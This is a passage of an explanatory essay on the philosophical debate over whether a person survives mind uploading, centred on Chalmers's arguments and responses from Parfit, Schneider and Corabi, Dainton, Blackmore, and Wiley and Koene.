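# Mind Uploading and Personal Identity: The Philosophical Debate of 2010 to 2016

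## What did philosophers mean by surviving an upload?

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's functioning. Philosophers took up the idea because it sharpens the old metaphysical question of what makes someone today the same person as someone at a later date. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers raised the issue with other philosophers in 2010, and much of what they wrote about uploading over the next six years responds to him.

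Suppose a woman has a few weeks to live, and a clinic offers to freeze her brain, scan it and run a working copy on a computer. The copy, or upload, will have her memories and sense of humour, and it will answer to her name. That may be enough for her family, but she wants to know whether she will be the one who wakes up. The clinic is offering her a cure if she will, but otherwise it is offering to end her life early and leave a likeness behind.

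### Kinds of uploading

What counts as surviving an upload may depend on how the upload is done. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) sorted the methods by speed and by what happens to the original brain.

The clinic offers scan-and-copy uploading, in which technicians scan a brain and build a working copy from the data. One method, serial sectioning, is to freeze the brain, slice it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections in each layer, and load the results into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. This is destructive uploading, because the slicing destroys the original brain. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner precise enough to record the activity of individual neurons and synapses in a living brain, and Chalmers saw no near prospect of one when he wrote. He also suggested that a company might freeze a brain shortly after death and scan it in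 a later century, or that a future superintelligence might attempt a "reconstructive" upload of a dead person from medical data, video, letters and the testimony of friends.

Gradual uploading replaces the brain a part at a time. In Chalmers's version, a tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns to simulate its behaviour and connections, and then takes its place. The robot moves on to the next neuron and repeats this until artificial parts do all the brain's work, which might take years or hours. Nothing of the original brain is left at the end, so gradual uploading is also destructive, although Chalmers's own example of "destructive uploading" is the slicing method. As the replacement gets faster, it approaches a limit that Chalmers calls instant uploading, in which the whole brain is replaced at once.

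### Would the upload be conscious?

Chalmers split the dying woman's question into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be her. He calls a being conscious if there is something it is like for that being to see, hear, feel and think. If the upload has no experience, she has arguably ceased to exist, however well it imitates her. Even a conscious upload could be somebody else, so the question of identity would remain open.

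Biological theorists of consciousness hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious. Functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. Chalmers placed Ned Block and John Searle on the biological side, and Daniel Dennett and himself on the functionalist side. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, which reissues this part of his article as a book chapter, begins by noting that nobody can explain how neurons give rise to experience, or how silicon circuits could. He knows of no difference in principle that would let one do it and not the other. On its own this is fairly weak support for functionalism, because we do at least know that brains give rise to experience.

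Chalmers's main argument uses gradual uploading and concerns a functional isomorph of the brain, a system whose parts interact in the same pattern as the brain's parts, whatever they are made of. Each artificial component has exactly the same inputs and outputs as the neuron or other functionally important part of the brain it replaces. Such a system is possible only if a computer can reproduce what neurons do, which Chalmers assumes. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons are not fixed components, since they keep adapting to new situations. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that a simulation can include this adaptation too, though it would need much more biochemical detail.

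Under his assumption, the woman behaves throughout the replacement exactly as she would have without it. If she said she was conscious at the start, she still says so at the end, when none of her neurons remain. During the replacement, her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded, or stayed.

Suppose a person's consciousness vanished suddenly when a single component of her brain was replaced. Chalmers imagines dividing that component into ten or more smaller ones and replacing them one at a time. Her consciousness would then either fade across the smaller steps or vanish at one of them, and if it vanished, he would divide that component again. A defender of sudden disappearance must eventually claim that replacing one neuron, or a fragment of one, can take a person from rich experience to none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.

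If her consciousness instead faded, at some midpoint she would have lost part of her experience. She might still see but no longer hear, or see only in black and white, yet still discuss music and colours as she always did. She would probably also believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it also implausible that a conscious being could be so badly out of touch with her own consciousness. He concludes that she would most likely stay fully conscious throughout, and therefore that a complete upload would be fully conscious.

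The argument depends mostly on the step about fading. A biological theorist can point out that the woman's calm reports are no evidence, because the set-up guarantees the same reports whether or not her experience survives. Chalmers relies on a different objection, that the rival view separates her beliefs about her experience from the experience itself, on a huge scale and with no malfunction anywhere in the system. The strength of this objection depends on how closely one thinks the two are connected. He concedes that it remains logically possible for the process to turn everyone into zombies, beings who act normally and feel nothing. He also predicts that people who see friends and relatives come through partial uploading unchanged will stop taking the zombie hypothesis seriously. That may well be true, but those people could still be wrong.

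If the argument works, consciousness is what Chalmers calls an organisational invariant, a property that any two systems with the same pattern of causal organisation must share. Being a computer is such a property, since a simulated computer is a computer, but being wet is not, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Richard Brown argued against the principle of invariance, and Massimo Pigliucci doubted that an upload would be conscious at all. Dennett thought that if gradual replacement shows that the right organisation is sufficient for consciousness, Chalmers should give up his view that complete physical knowledge of a system leaves questions about its experience unanswered.

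### The identical twin

Chalmers shows with a short thought experiment that a conscious upload with all the woman's memories would not prove that she had survived.

Chalmers imagines a twin whose brain and body match his own molecule for molecule. The twin is a functional isomorph of Chalmers, so by the argument above the two have the same kinds of conscious states. Yet Chalmers would live if someone killed the twin, and he would die if someone killed him and spared the twin. The twin's survival might console him a little, but it would not be his own survival.

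The case separates two senses of "the same". Two things are qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike, as two new copies of a novel are. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. A woman of eighty is numerically identical to the girl she once was, although the two are hardly alike. Chalmers and his twin are qualitatively identical but numerically distinct. A person who asks whether she will survive is normally asking about numerical identity.

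So personal identity is not an organisational invariant. An upload may reproduce the woman's organisation perfectly, but that alone cannot make the upload her. The twin case proves no more than this. Nobody made the twin from Chalmers, whereas the clinic makes the upload from the woman's own brain, so its memories come from hers. Someone who hopes to survive an upload can therefore say that identity requires both the right organisation and the right history. Theories of personal identity disagree mainly about what counts as the right history.

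### Theories of personal identity

Chalmers describes two extreme views of survival that almost nobody holds. On the first, a person survives only as long as exactly the same matter does, so losing a single molecule from the brain is fatal. On the second, having the same sort of conscious states is enough, so it makes no important difference to Chalmers whether he or his twin is killed. Most theorists fall between these views and look for some kind of continuity.

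On biological theories, a person survives only if a brain or a living organism survives intact. Psychological theories require mental continuity, in which memories persist and later mental states arise from earlier ones in the right way. According to closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, provided the relation is close enough.

In a student thesis, *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) imagines a patient with hours to live after a car crash. Her doctors can upload her mind to a supercomputer that will control a new, brainless body, or they can attempt a dangerous transplant of her own brain into such a body. If she thinks that she goes where her brain goes, she should choose the transplant, whatever the odds. If she holds a psychological theory and believes that uploads are conscious, she can compare the risks of the two operations.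 If she thinks that she is the whole organism, neither operation seems to save her, because both leave that organism behind.

Closest-continuer theorists hold that a patient survives as her upload if the scan destroys her brain, because the upload is then her closest continuer. If her brain keeps working, she carries on in her old body and the upload is someone else.

### Parfit's cases

Chalmers wrote that he was largely extending the work of the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses cases very like uploading but never mentions uploading itself.

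In teletransportation, a machine records the state of a traveller's body, destroys the body, and makes a molecule-for-molecule duplicate out of new matter. Optimists say that the traveller survives, while pessimists say that the machine kills the traveller and makes a replica. The replica has an ordinary biological brain, whereas uploading keeps only the brain's functional organisation and changes the material. Teletransportation is therefore the cleaner test of views about identity, because hardly anyone would doubt that the replica is conscious.

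The other case is fission, in which one person, A, divides into two successors, B and C, with equal claims to be A. Surgeons separate the two hemispheres of A's brain and put them in different bodies, and both work well. If A is identical to both B and C, then B must be identical to C, because identity is transitive. But B and C are two people, who may soon live in different cities and think different thoughts. Saying that A is B alone seems arbitrary, since C has just as good a claim.

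Parfit suggested in response that A is identical to neither successor but stands in a special relation to both, which he named R, and that R is what matters when we care about our own future. Chalmers remarks that one might call this relation survival. "Survival" then has two meanings, so the dying woman may be asking whether she and the upload will be numerically one person, or whether her relation to the upload will contain whatever makes ordinary survival worth wanting. A follower of Parfit could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Philosophers in the uploading debate moved between these readings, as Chalmers did when he built one argument for optimism about uploading and another for pessimism.

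### How the debate began

Chalmers came to uploading through artificial intelligence. Most of his 2010 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* concerns the "singularity", the hypothesis that machines better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, until their intelligence far exceeded ours. He saw four options for humans in such a world: extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration, which means becoming superintelligent ourselves. He preferred integration, and he thought that in the long run nobody could match the machines' speed and capacity while keeping a biological brain. Uploading was therefore the way to integrate, but it would help the people who uploaded only if they survived the process.

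Uziel Awret, who became the symposium's guest editor, recalls in *Introduction* (2012) that the plan for it came out of a party at a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given a talk on the subject. The 26 commentaries, by philosophers, AI researchers, an economist, a physicist and others, filled two special issues of the journal in 2012. Chalmers counted about twelve that dealt mainly with whether there would be a singularity or human-level AI. Only three were mainly about personal identity: one by the psychologist Susan Blackmore, one by the philosopher Barry Dainton, and one by the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers answered these three in a section he warned would be philosophically technical.

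Two years later, *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick 2014) covered uploading at greater length, with 21 chapters on uploaded and machine minds. It reprinted Chalmers's pages on uploading, followed by Pigliucci's criticism, a new chapter by Corabi and Schneider, and chapters by Nicholas Agar and Mark Walker on whether uploading is a sensible choice and whether it preserves identity. Awret's anthology of the singularity debate came out in 2016.

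### What philosophers said in surveys

Two large surveys give some idea of how the profession divides. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, ran the first in November 2009. It invited 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments, most of them in English-speaking countries and strong in analytic philosophy, and 931 completed the survey. No question mentioned uploading, but one asked whether teletransportation with new matter is survival or death. Chalmers reports that 38% accepted or leaned toward survival and 31% toward death. In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) give slightly different figures of 36.2% for survival and 31.1% for death. The remaining 32.7% were undecided, skipped the question or answered in some other way.

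The survey also included a question about theories of personal identity. The possible answers included the further-fact view but not the closest-continuer theory. On the further-fact view, all the physical and mental facts about systems at each time still leave open whether a person survived. Chalmers presents the answers to both questions together.

| Theory of personal identity | Share of respondents | Teletransportation is survival | Teletransportation is death |
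|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

Philosophers' views on whether the traveller survives tended to match their theories of personal identity, but not always. More than a fifth of those who favoured a psychological theory thought that the traveller dies. They can consistently hold both views if they think that a working brain has to maintain the continuity of mental life in the normal way.

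The second survey, in the autumn of 2020, did ask about uploading. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the wording as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of the philosophers who answered, 27.5% accepted or leaned toward survival, 54.2% accepted or leaned toward death, and 18.4% answered some other way. PhilPapers had invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 completed the survey. Only a sixth of them were assigned the uploading question, which was an additional one, but the others could choose to answer it. It received about a thousand answers in all.

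In 2020, PhilPapers put the teletransporter question to everybody again, and 35.2% chose survival and 40.1% death. Only 27.5% chose survival for uploading that year, so philosophers were more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, even if the two groups of respondents did not match exactly. The earlier survey's 38% is less comparable with the 27.5% because it was for teletransportation. The 2020 survey also covered a much broader group of philosophers, and its percentages leave out anyone who skipped a question or felt too unfamiliar with it.

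Doubts about machine consciousness probably account for some of that gap. In the same survey, 39.2% accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious and 26.8% rejected it, and anyone who rejects it has a reason to answer "death" that is unrelated to personal identity. PhilPapers did not separate Chalmers's two questions, and it did not specify whether the emulation replaces the brain all at once or one neuron at a time.

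## Why did Chalmers find good arguments on both sides?

The speed of an upload matters a great deal to Chalmers, though PhilPapers left it out of its question. When he discusses identity, he mostly assumes that uploads are conscious people. He then gives one argument that destructive uploading ends the original person's life and another that the person survives it. The pessimistic argument starts from a scan that leaves the brain unharmed, and the optimistic one starts from a slow replacement of the brain.

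### When the original lives on

Suppose that technicians scanned a man called Dave yesterday and started his upload without damaging his brain. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers names BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. Most people would let BioDave keep Dave's possessions and his friends, and the obvious explanation is that BioDave is Dave. The argument runs:

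1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, then he is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

The reasoning is valid, so an optimist has to reject a premise or explain why the conclusion is harmless. The second premise is attractive because destroying a brain seems an odd way to turn a copy into Dave. DigiDave comes from the same scan and has the same memories whatever happens to the body in the clinic. Parfit makes the same comparison with teletransportation in *The Unimportance of Identity*. If the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, we may agree that the replica on Mars is someone else, and that may shake our belief that the traveller survives when the scanner destroys his body.

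Closest-continuer theorists reject the second premise, since on their theory DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave does not exist. Dave's survival as DigiDave then depends on what happens to someone else. Suppose DigiDave wakes up in another country while Dave's body lies in the clinic. If the surgeon destroys the brain, DigiDave is Dave. If she leaves it intact, DigiDave is a new person, although nothing about DigiDave himself differs. Chalmers notes that some people will find this unacceptable. It isn't a contradiction, since winning a race also depends on the other runners, but being a particular person does not seem to be like winning a race.

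An optimist could insist instead that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so he must be Dave too. Since identity is transitive, BioDave and DigiDave would then be the same person. Yet BioDave may be asleep in bed while DigiDave is awake in a virtual city, and one person cannot be asleep and awake at the same time.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission. Dave is then identical to neither of his successors, BioDave and DigiDave, but survives as both because he stands in Parfit's relation R to each. As Uzquiano explains in *What Matters in Survival*, this requires using "survive" in a sense that does not entail identity. The optimist can accept that DigiDave is not identical to Dave, but add that BioDave isn't either and that neither fact is a loss.

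If BioDave and DigiDave are on a par, the consequences for property and friendship are awkward. It is hard to see, for example, why BioDave should keep the house. In Parfit's split-brain case, each successor gets half the brain, but here BioDave has all of Dave's brain and DigiDave has none. Only someone who already thinks mental continuity is enough for survival will call that an even division, so the fission reply is unlikely to persuade a biological theorist.

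### One per cent a month

For the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same work. A month later they replace another 1%, and they continue for 100 months, a little over eight years, until the whole brain is silicon. Chalmers assumes that Dave has the same sort of conscious states throughout. He writes Dave₁ for the person after one month, Daveₙ for the person after n months, and argues:

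1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.

The second premise follows from the transitivity of identity. If Dave₁ is Dave and Dave₂ is Dave₁, then Dave₂ is Dave, and so on up to Dave₁₀₀. The first premise is plausible because a change of 1% seems too small to end a life. If an opponent claims that one month's change is fatal, Chalmers divides that month's work into ever smaller replacements, as he did in the argument about consciousness, until the opponent must say that replacing one neuron can kill a person. In that case, the neurons we lose every day might be killing us without our noticing.

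The obvious objection is that this is a sorites, an argument in which many harmless steps add up to a harmful one. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Perhaps for some months in the middle, it is neither true nor false that the patient is Dave. Or perhaps survival comes in degrees, and the surgeons would kill Dave gradually without any single operation killing him. He would survive almost completely as Dave₁, rather less as Dave₅₀ and hardly at all as Dave₁₀₀.

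Chalmers replies that it is counterintuitive for survival to be a matter of degree or to have no definite answer. Parfit agrees but thinks we should believe it anyway. He imagines a range of single operations, each replacing a different proportion of a person's cells, from none to all. If the patient survives at one end of the range and not at the other, either there is a sharp borderline or some cases have no answer. A borderline would mean that a few extra cells made the difference between life and death. Nobody could ever find it, because whoever wakes up will always believe that he is the patient. Parfit concludes that in the middle cases the question of whether the patient survives is empty, and that we can know everything that happened without answering it.

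Chalmers's better reply is that the objection gives no reason to think that Dave is dying rather than carrying on. Our bodies replace the matter in our brains over the years, and if slow replacement kills Dave, it may be killing everyone. This seems right about replacement itself, but it is a weaker answer to a biological theorist, who can point out that the body replaces living tissue with more living tissue, whereas the surgeons put in silicon.

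### A single stream of consciousness

Chalmers makes what he considers the best case for gradual uploading by supposing that Dave is conscious the whole time. Replacing one neuron or a small group will not interrupt his consciousness from one moment to the next. If his consciousness is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous throughout the process and forms a single stream. If there is a single stream, the original person survives.

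The step from moments to the whole process looks like another sorites, but philosophers dispute the last step most. Chalmers refers readers to Barry Dainton for a defence of continuity's importance and to Peter Unger for the opposite view. He himself calls continuity of consciousness an extremely strong basis for saying that a person continues. In his 2012 reply to Dainton, he was a little more cautious. He thought it might be conceivable for selves to swap in and out of a single stream of consciousness, so that it belonged to one subject at the start and another at the end. Continuity would then be very good evidence of survival but would not guarantee it.

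### Speeding up

If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he would not survive one that takes hours or minutes. At 1% a second, the replacement takes under two minutes, and at 10% a second it takes ten seconds. At that speed the machines replace large pieces of brain from one moment to the next, and Chalmers admits that the case for continuity is weaker. He still sees no difference in principle between minutes and seconds, or between a few seconds and no time at all. Instant uploading is the limit of speeding up gradual uploading, so if Dave survives gradual uploading, he also survives instant uploading as DigiDave.

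The limit of a sequence can lack a property that every number in the sequence has. The numbers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all greater than zero, but their limit is zero. Chalmers grants that instant uploading might be different in some such way, and says only that this is not obvious. The argument would need a further step to cover the dying woman at the clinic, because her technicians would slice up her frozen brain and start the upload afterwards, leaving a gap in which nothing performed the brain's functions.

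The pessimist's best reply, in Chalmers's view, is that the intermediate stages carry identity from one system to the next. In gradual uploading, each new part joins a working system, most of which stays in place. Instant uploading has no such stages. People often make the same point about the ship of Theseus. If its owners replace the planks one by one over many years, the result seems to be the same ship, and it probably would be even if the work took only days or minutes. A duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers doubts that the comparison settles much about people, because whether it is the same ship is partly a question of how we use words, and whether a person survives seems to be more than that.

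Parfit uses the ship to argue in the opposite direction. A patient needs new brain cells, and surgeons can either replace a hundredth of his brain in each of a hundred operations, or remove all the old parts before putting in the new ones. He ends up with the same new cells either way. If identity depends on the brain's continued existence, the patient survives the gradual replacement but dies if all the old parts are removed first. Parfit accepts this, but he doesn't believe it can matter whether the surgeons alternate between removing and inserting parts. If the patient's death consists only in that difference, then his death doesn't matter in this case either.

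This rests on Parfit's general principle that when one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can be important. The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that the other facts can also get their importance from the fact they make up, so the order of the surgery matters because it determines whether the patient lives. He added that if all facts consist in facts about particles, Parfit's principle would imply that nothing matters. Parfit replied that by "consists in" he means a closer relation than the one between particles and everything else. Someone who knew all about the patient's physical and mental continuity, and understood the concept of a person, could work out whether the patient survived, but knowing how the particles moved would not be enough. That answers the objection about particles, but only someone who already agrees that survival consists in such continuities will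 accept the rest of his reply.

### Do the two conclusions conflict?

Chalmers says the pessimistic and optimistic arguments cannot both be sound, because their conclusions are diametrically opposed. But as he words them, the pessimistic conclusion is that DigiDave *is not identical to* Dave, and the optimistic conclusion is that Dave *survives as* DigiDave. These contradict each other only if surviving as someone requires being identical to that person.

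Parfit denies that identity is what matters in survival. If surgeons destroyed half of his brain and transplanted the other half, he would survive. If they instead transplanted both halves into different bodies, he would be related to each new person exactly as he was to the single survivor. He cannot be identical to both, yet his relation to each lacks nothing that it had in the first case. Parfit meant to attack the view that what matters is being identical with someone alive at the later time. In *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, Gustafsson (2018) argues that Parfit's argument does not refute this view, and develops a version that does.

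If Parfit is right, both of Chalmers's conclusions can be true. The upload would not be Dave, but Dave would have what he wanted from survival. Chalmers's numbered argument about gradual uploading is about identity, while the one about instant uploading is about survival. If we use the same term in both, the conclusions conflict again, but one side's argument can be answered. If the term is identity, a pessimist can block the step from gradual to instant uploading by appealing to the intermediate stages. If it is Parfit's kind of survival, the pessimistic argument fails at the start, because on the fission reply Dave survives as DigiDave even while BioDave is alive. The two replies that Chalmers rates most highly can therefore both be correct, one about identity and the other about survival. What someone should do at the clinic then depends on whether she has reason to care about identity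 or survival.

### Further facts and Edenic survival

Many people feel that even if they knew everything about the physical and mental states of Dave and DigiDave at every moment, and how each state caused the next, they would still not know whether Dave had survived, and would very much want to. Those who hold the further-fact view think there really is something left to find out. Chalmers defines it as a view about what such knowledge leaves open, so a materialist can hold it. On a stronger version, the missing fact involves something nonphysical, such as a self.

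Chalmers calls the deep kind of survival that people have in mind "Edenic", as if we had it in the Garden of Eden. In his 2012 reply, he describes it as a matter of primitive facts about the identity of subjects, which do not reduce to any others.

On the deflationary view there is no Edenic survival. We have only biological, causal and psychological links to the people we will be tomorrow, and there is nothing further to find out. Nobody survives a night's sleep in the Edenic sense either, so uploading is not much worse than waking up. Uploading lacks the biological link, which may have some value, but Chalmers thinks the difference is small at most. Parfit treats psychological continuity as the link that matters most, but Chalmers sees no reason to single it out once we have given up Edenic survival.

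Parfit rejects further facts because he thinks they would require souls, for which we have no good evidence, and because he finds a sharp borderline between life and death incredible. Chalmers answers that someone who believes in Edenic survival need not think it is all or nothing. But he does not claim that Edenic survival exists. He is certain that he is conscious, but not that he survives in the Edenic sense from one day to the next.

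Chalmers drew these conclusions for the different kinds of uploading:

| Kind of uploading | On the further-fact view | On the deflationary view |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Plausibly survival, if consciousness is continuous | Close to as good as ordinary survival |
| Destructive scan-and-copy | Unclear | Reasonably close to as good as ordinary survival |
| Reconstructive, from records | Unclear | Reasonably close to as good as ordinary survival |
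| Nondestructive gradual, where one stream splits into two | The person can reasonably be said to survive as both | Depends on how we value each future; the biological successor may have the better claim |

Reconstructive uploading has its own difficulty if a person has an exact twin, because an upload made from her records would be just like one made from the twin's. A defender can say the upload is her because it was made from her records, but Chalmers finds it hard to see how choosing between two identical scans could determine which person wakes up.

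Chalmers also mentions an intermediate view, on which we survive in the Edenic sense only as long as a stream of consciousness lasts. He has some sympathy for this view but doesn't endorse it. It implies that someone who stayed conscious throughout a gradual upload would survive in this sense, but that someone who fell into dreamless sleep would not.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that the choice between these views is a problem for transhumanists, who hope to outgrow human limits through technology. Their usual reason for wanting to live on makes sense only if identity is a further fact, but their usual reason for thinking uploading would let them do so is that identity is just a matter of certain patterns. Chalmers has an answer either way, because he thinks that gradual uploading would plausibly preserve a person even if survival is a further fact, and that the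 future can still matter to us if it isn't.

### Living without a lasting self

Chalmers noted that a gloomier way to state the deflationary view is that nobody lasts from one moment to the next. In her 2012 commentary, *She won't be me*, Blackmore accepts this claim and finds it liberating. She thinks each human body gives rise to many brief selves, sometimes with long gaps between them and sometimes with several at once. On her account, the self who finished her article was not the one who started it. These selves resemble one another because the body keeps its memories, habits and skills. Each new self remembers what earlier ones did and wrongly believes it is the same self.

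She still finds reasons to look after her future selves. They can finish the projects she cares about now and continue habits of kindness that help the people around her. She also wants everyone to be happy, including whoever will have the headache if she drinks the last glass of wine. She takes the same attitude to uploads. She thinks that none of them will be her, and that it is more important to ask whether they will be happy.

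These are good reasons, but most of them apply equally to other people. They do not explain why anyone should dread her own headache tomorrow in a way she doesn't dread a neighbour's. Parfit observes that he might care more about his child's pain than about his own, but he cannot fearfully anticipate his child's pain. He believes this special concern for oneself may weaken, and prove groundless, once we stop thinking of our identity as a deep fact.

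By 2012 Chalmers was leaning the same way. In his original article he had written that biological, causal and psychological links each give us some reason to care about our successors. He now doubted this, because we seem to value those links mainly as signs of Edenic survival, and without such survival they give us much less reason to care. To the extent that he accepted a deflationary view, he thought that special concern for one's own future was irrational, or at best that there was no reason for or against it, though he found it "impossible to abandon". He thought that if people came to feel the same concern for their future uploads, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival.

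### Chalmers's verdict

Chalmers can give practical advice without choosing between the further-fact and deflationary views, because gradual uploading is at least as good as the alternatives on both. When he reprinted these pages in 2014, he left out the discussion of the two views but kept the conclusion that gradual uploading is "certainly the safest method". He extends the advice to enhancement, saying that someone who wants a wholly different cognitive design should change one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage.

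Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and he would happily choose it over continuing in an increasingly slow biological body. His instincts also favour optimism about destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before undergoing it.

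## Does gradual replacement preserve a person where scanning and copying does not?

Chalmers advised people to upload gradually because he thought gradual replacement might keep a person alive where scanning and copying would not. Schneider and Corabi (2012), in *Metaphysics of Uploading*, argued that a person survives neither procedure. Barry Dainton, writing in the same symposium, thought a person survives gradual replacement but not scanning. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argued that a person survives either both procedures or neither.

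### A jump from brain to computer

Schneider and Corabi start by asking what sort of thing a person is. On a substance view, an object is more than a collection of properties. A tomato's redness and roundness belong to something underneath them, which philosophers call a substratum. On a bundle view, there is no substratum, and the tomato is just those properties occurring together.

The problem with scanning is easiest to see on a substance view, which holds that a person is a substratum with mental properties. That substratum would have to get from the brain to the computer. Chalmers illustrates the objection with someone who is in Australia in a biological body at one moment and in the United States as an upload the next, without passing through anywhere in between. Objects do not seem to move like that. In a passage that Wiley and Koene quote, Schneider and Corabi call such motion "oddly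 discontinuous" and consider it a problem even over a short distance. On a bundle view no substratum has to move, so the objection is less pressing, but Schneider and Corabi say their main arguments do not depend on choosing between the two views.

Chalmers answered that some objects do move in this way. Yale University's move to New Haven could have taken effect by decree, in which case the university would have changed places without crossing the land between. One can also imagine it existing briefly in both places, or nowhere for a while. An electronic database can also move this way, when a technician copies it to a new machine and wipes the old one. Chalmers considered whether people might differ from universities by being fundamental, meaning that nothing more basic makes them up. But Schneider and Corabi intended their argument to work for materialists, who don't think people are fundamental.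 And if people are nonphysical souls, there is little reason to expect them to move as physical things do.

Chalmers's examples refute the general claim that no object can jump, but it is less clear that they show a person can. A university can move to another town by decree because its location depends partly on where its members and the law agree it is, but a chair cannot, even though it is no more fundamental than a university. A materialist who thinks that a person is more like a chair can accept the Yale example and still deny that a person can jump.

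### Is there a moment when the upload is born?

Schneider and Corabi raised the same objection to gradual uploading. They placed the jump at the "dramatic moment" when the host computer assembles the data and "the isomorph is born". Chalmers suspected they had the wrong procedure in mind. In gradual uploading as he describes it, a working system is present throughout, and if the person moves at all, she moves one neuron at a time.

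Schneider and Corabi seem right about a device that would destroy one neuron a second, store the data, and run nothing until it had finished. That would be scan-and-copy uploading done slowly, and it would have the dramatic moment they describe. Chalmers seems right about his own procedure, which has no such moment because each artificial neuron starts working while the rest of the brain is still running.

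They also argue that if gradual uploading preserves continuity of consciousness, it could do so in several places at once. One woman might then have two uploads, each with a stream of consciousness that continues hers. The two cannot both be identical to her, so continuity alone could not make an upload her.

Chalmers found this claim much less obvious than they did, because a gradual upload has to work together with the original brain from the start. Suppose surgeons make two artificial copies of one region. If only one copy affects the rest of the brain, the other is a backup outside the working system. If both affect it, and either would have been enough alone, Chalmers thinks it most natural to treat the whole as a single system. He allows that the surgeons might eventually separate the copies, leaving two independent systems that both continue the original's consciousness. He compares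 this to slowly splitting someone's brain while she is awake, and concludes that uploading adds no difficulty beyond those fission already raised.

That is a fair defence of uploading, but it weakens the argument that a single stream of consciousness preserves the person through a gradual upload. If a stream can divide, its continuity cannot guarantee identity. An optimist who relies on this argument must add that the stream does not branch, or accept survival without identity.

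After considering Chalmers's objections in 2014, Schneider and Corabi still saw considerable reason to doubt that instant destructive uploading preserves identity. They also saw good reason to doubt that gradual uploading does, since it raises "exactly the same issues". They doubted that either method even produces a "continuation" of the original person. That wording suggests that they would not accept a defense of uploading based on survival without identity.

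### Dainton on sleep

Dainton relies on continuity of consciousness more heavily than Chalmers does. Awret describes Dainton's approach as a way to resolve some problems in Parfit's account of identity. Dainton still has to explain how anyone survives dreamless sleep, which interrupts consciousness.

According to Chalmers, Dainton's solution is a broader relation called C-continuity. Two experiences are C-continuous if and only if they would have belonged to a single stream of consciousness had the systems that existed between them been conscious throughout. For example, a woman's brain continues to exist while she sleeps. Had it stayed conscious all night, her last experience before sleep and her first on waking would have belonged to a single stream, so on this view she survives the night.

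Gradual uploading meets the same condition even if the patient sleeps through the surgery, because at every stage there is a brain that is conscious or could be. Destructive scan-and-copy uploading fails it, because for a time there is only a sliced brain and a file of data, neither of which has the potential for consciousness.

Chalmers doubted that a fact about what would have happened can settle who actually woke up. Even if an unbroken stream always belongs to one subject, an interruption could end that subject and a new one could begin afterwards. In that case, the woman would have survived the night if she had stayed awake but did not survive sleeping through it, so C-continuity gives the wrong answer. Chalmers called this an initial reaction and allowed that he might be wrong, since Dainton had thought about the matter longer.

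C-continuity also needs a limit on what we may change when we imagine the gap filled with consciousness. We can easily imagine a sleeping brain awake, but to imagine a stored scan conscious, we would have to suppose that somebody was running it. Dainton can reply that the brain already has the potential for consciousness and the scan does not. But then the person seems to survive the night because her brain does, and the stream of consciousness she would have had is mainly a sign that her brain was still there.

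Dainton also thought that Chalmers's views were in tension. If continuity of consciousness secures identity, there is no room for either deflation or a further fact about who survives. Chalmers replied that this depends on how we define continuity. If a continuous stream is defined as having the same subject throughout, continuity does guarantee identity, but only because the definition already includes identity. He prefers q-continuity, which he models on Parfit's q-memory. A q-memory is like a memory of an experience, except that the experience may have been somebody else's. Similarly, two experiences can be q-continuous without our assuming that one subject has both, which leaves open the possibility that selves swap in and out of a single stream.

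### Can anyone accept one and reject the other?

Keith Wiley is a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation, and Randal Koene founded Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with whole brain emulation. They wrote against people who accept gradual replacement as survival but dismiss a scanned upload as "just a copy". To make the comparison strict, they assume that both procedures work perfectly and end with the same physical object, an artificial brain with billions of prosthetic neurons, the same down to the last atom. So their scanned upload is not a program on an ordinary computer. They link the two procedures through instant replacement:

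1. Scan-and-copy uploading preserves a person if and only if instant replacement does.
2. Instant replacement preserves a person if and only if gradual replacement does.
3. So scan-and-copy uploading preserves a person if and only if gradual replacement does.

For instant replacement, they imagine billions of devices like Chalmers's tiny robots, which first monitor the neurons and then all take over when someone flips a master switch. Scan-and-copy uploading that froze the brain at that same moment would produce an identical artificial brain. The main difference is that this brain might be across the room or across the universe.

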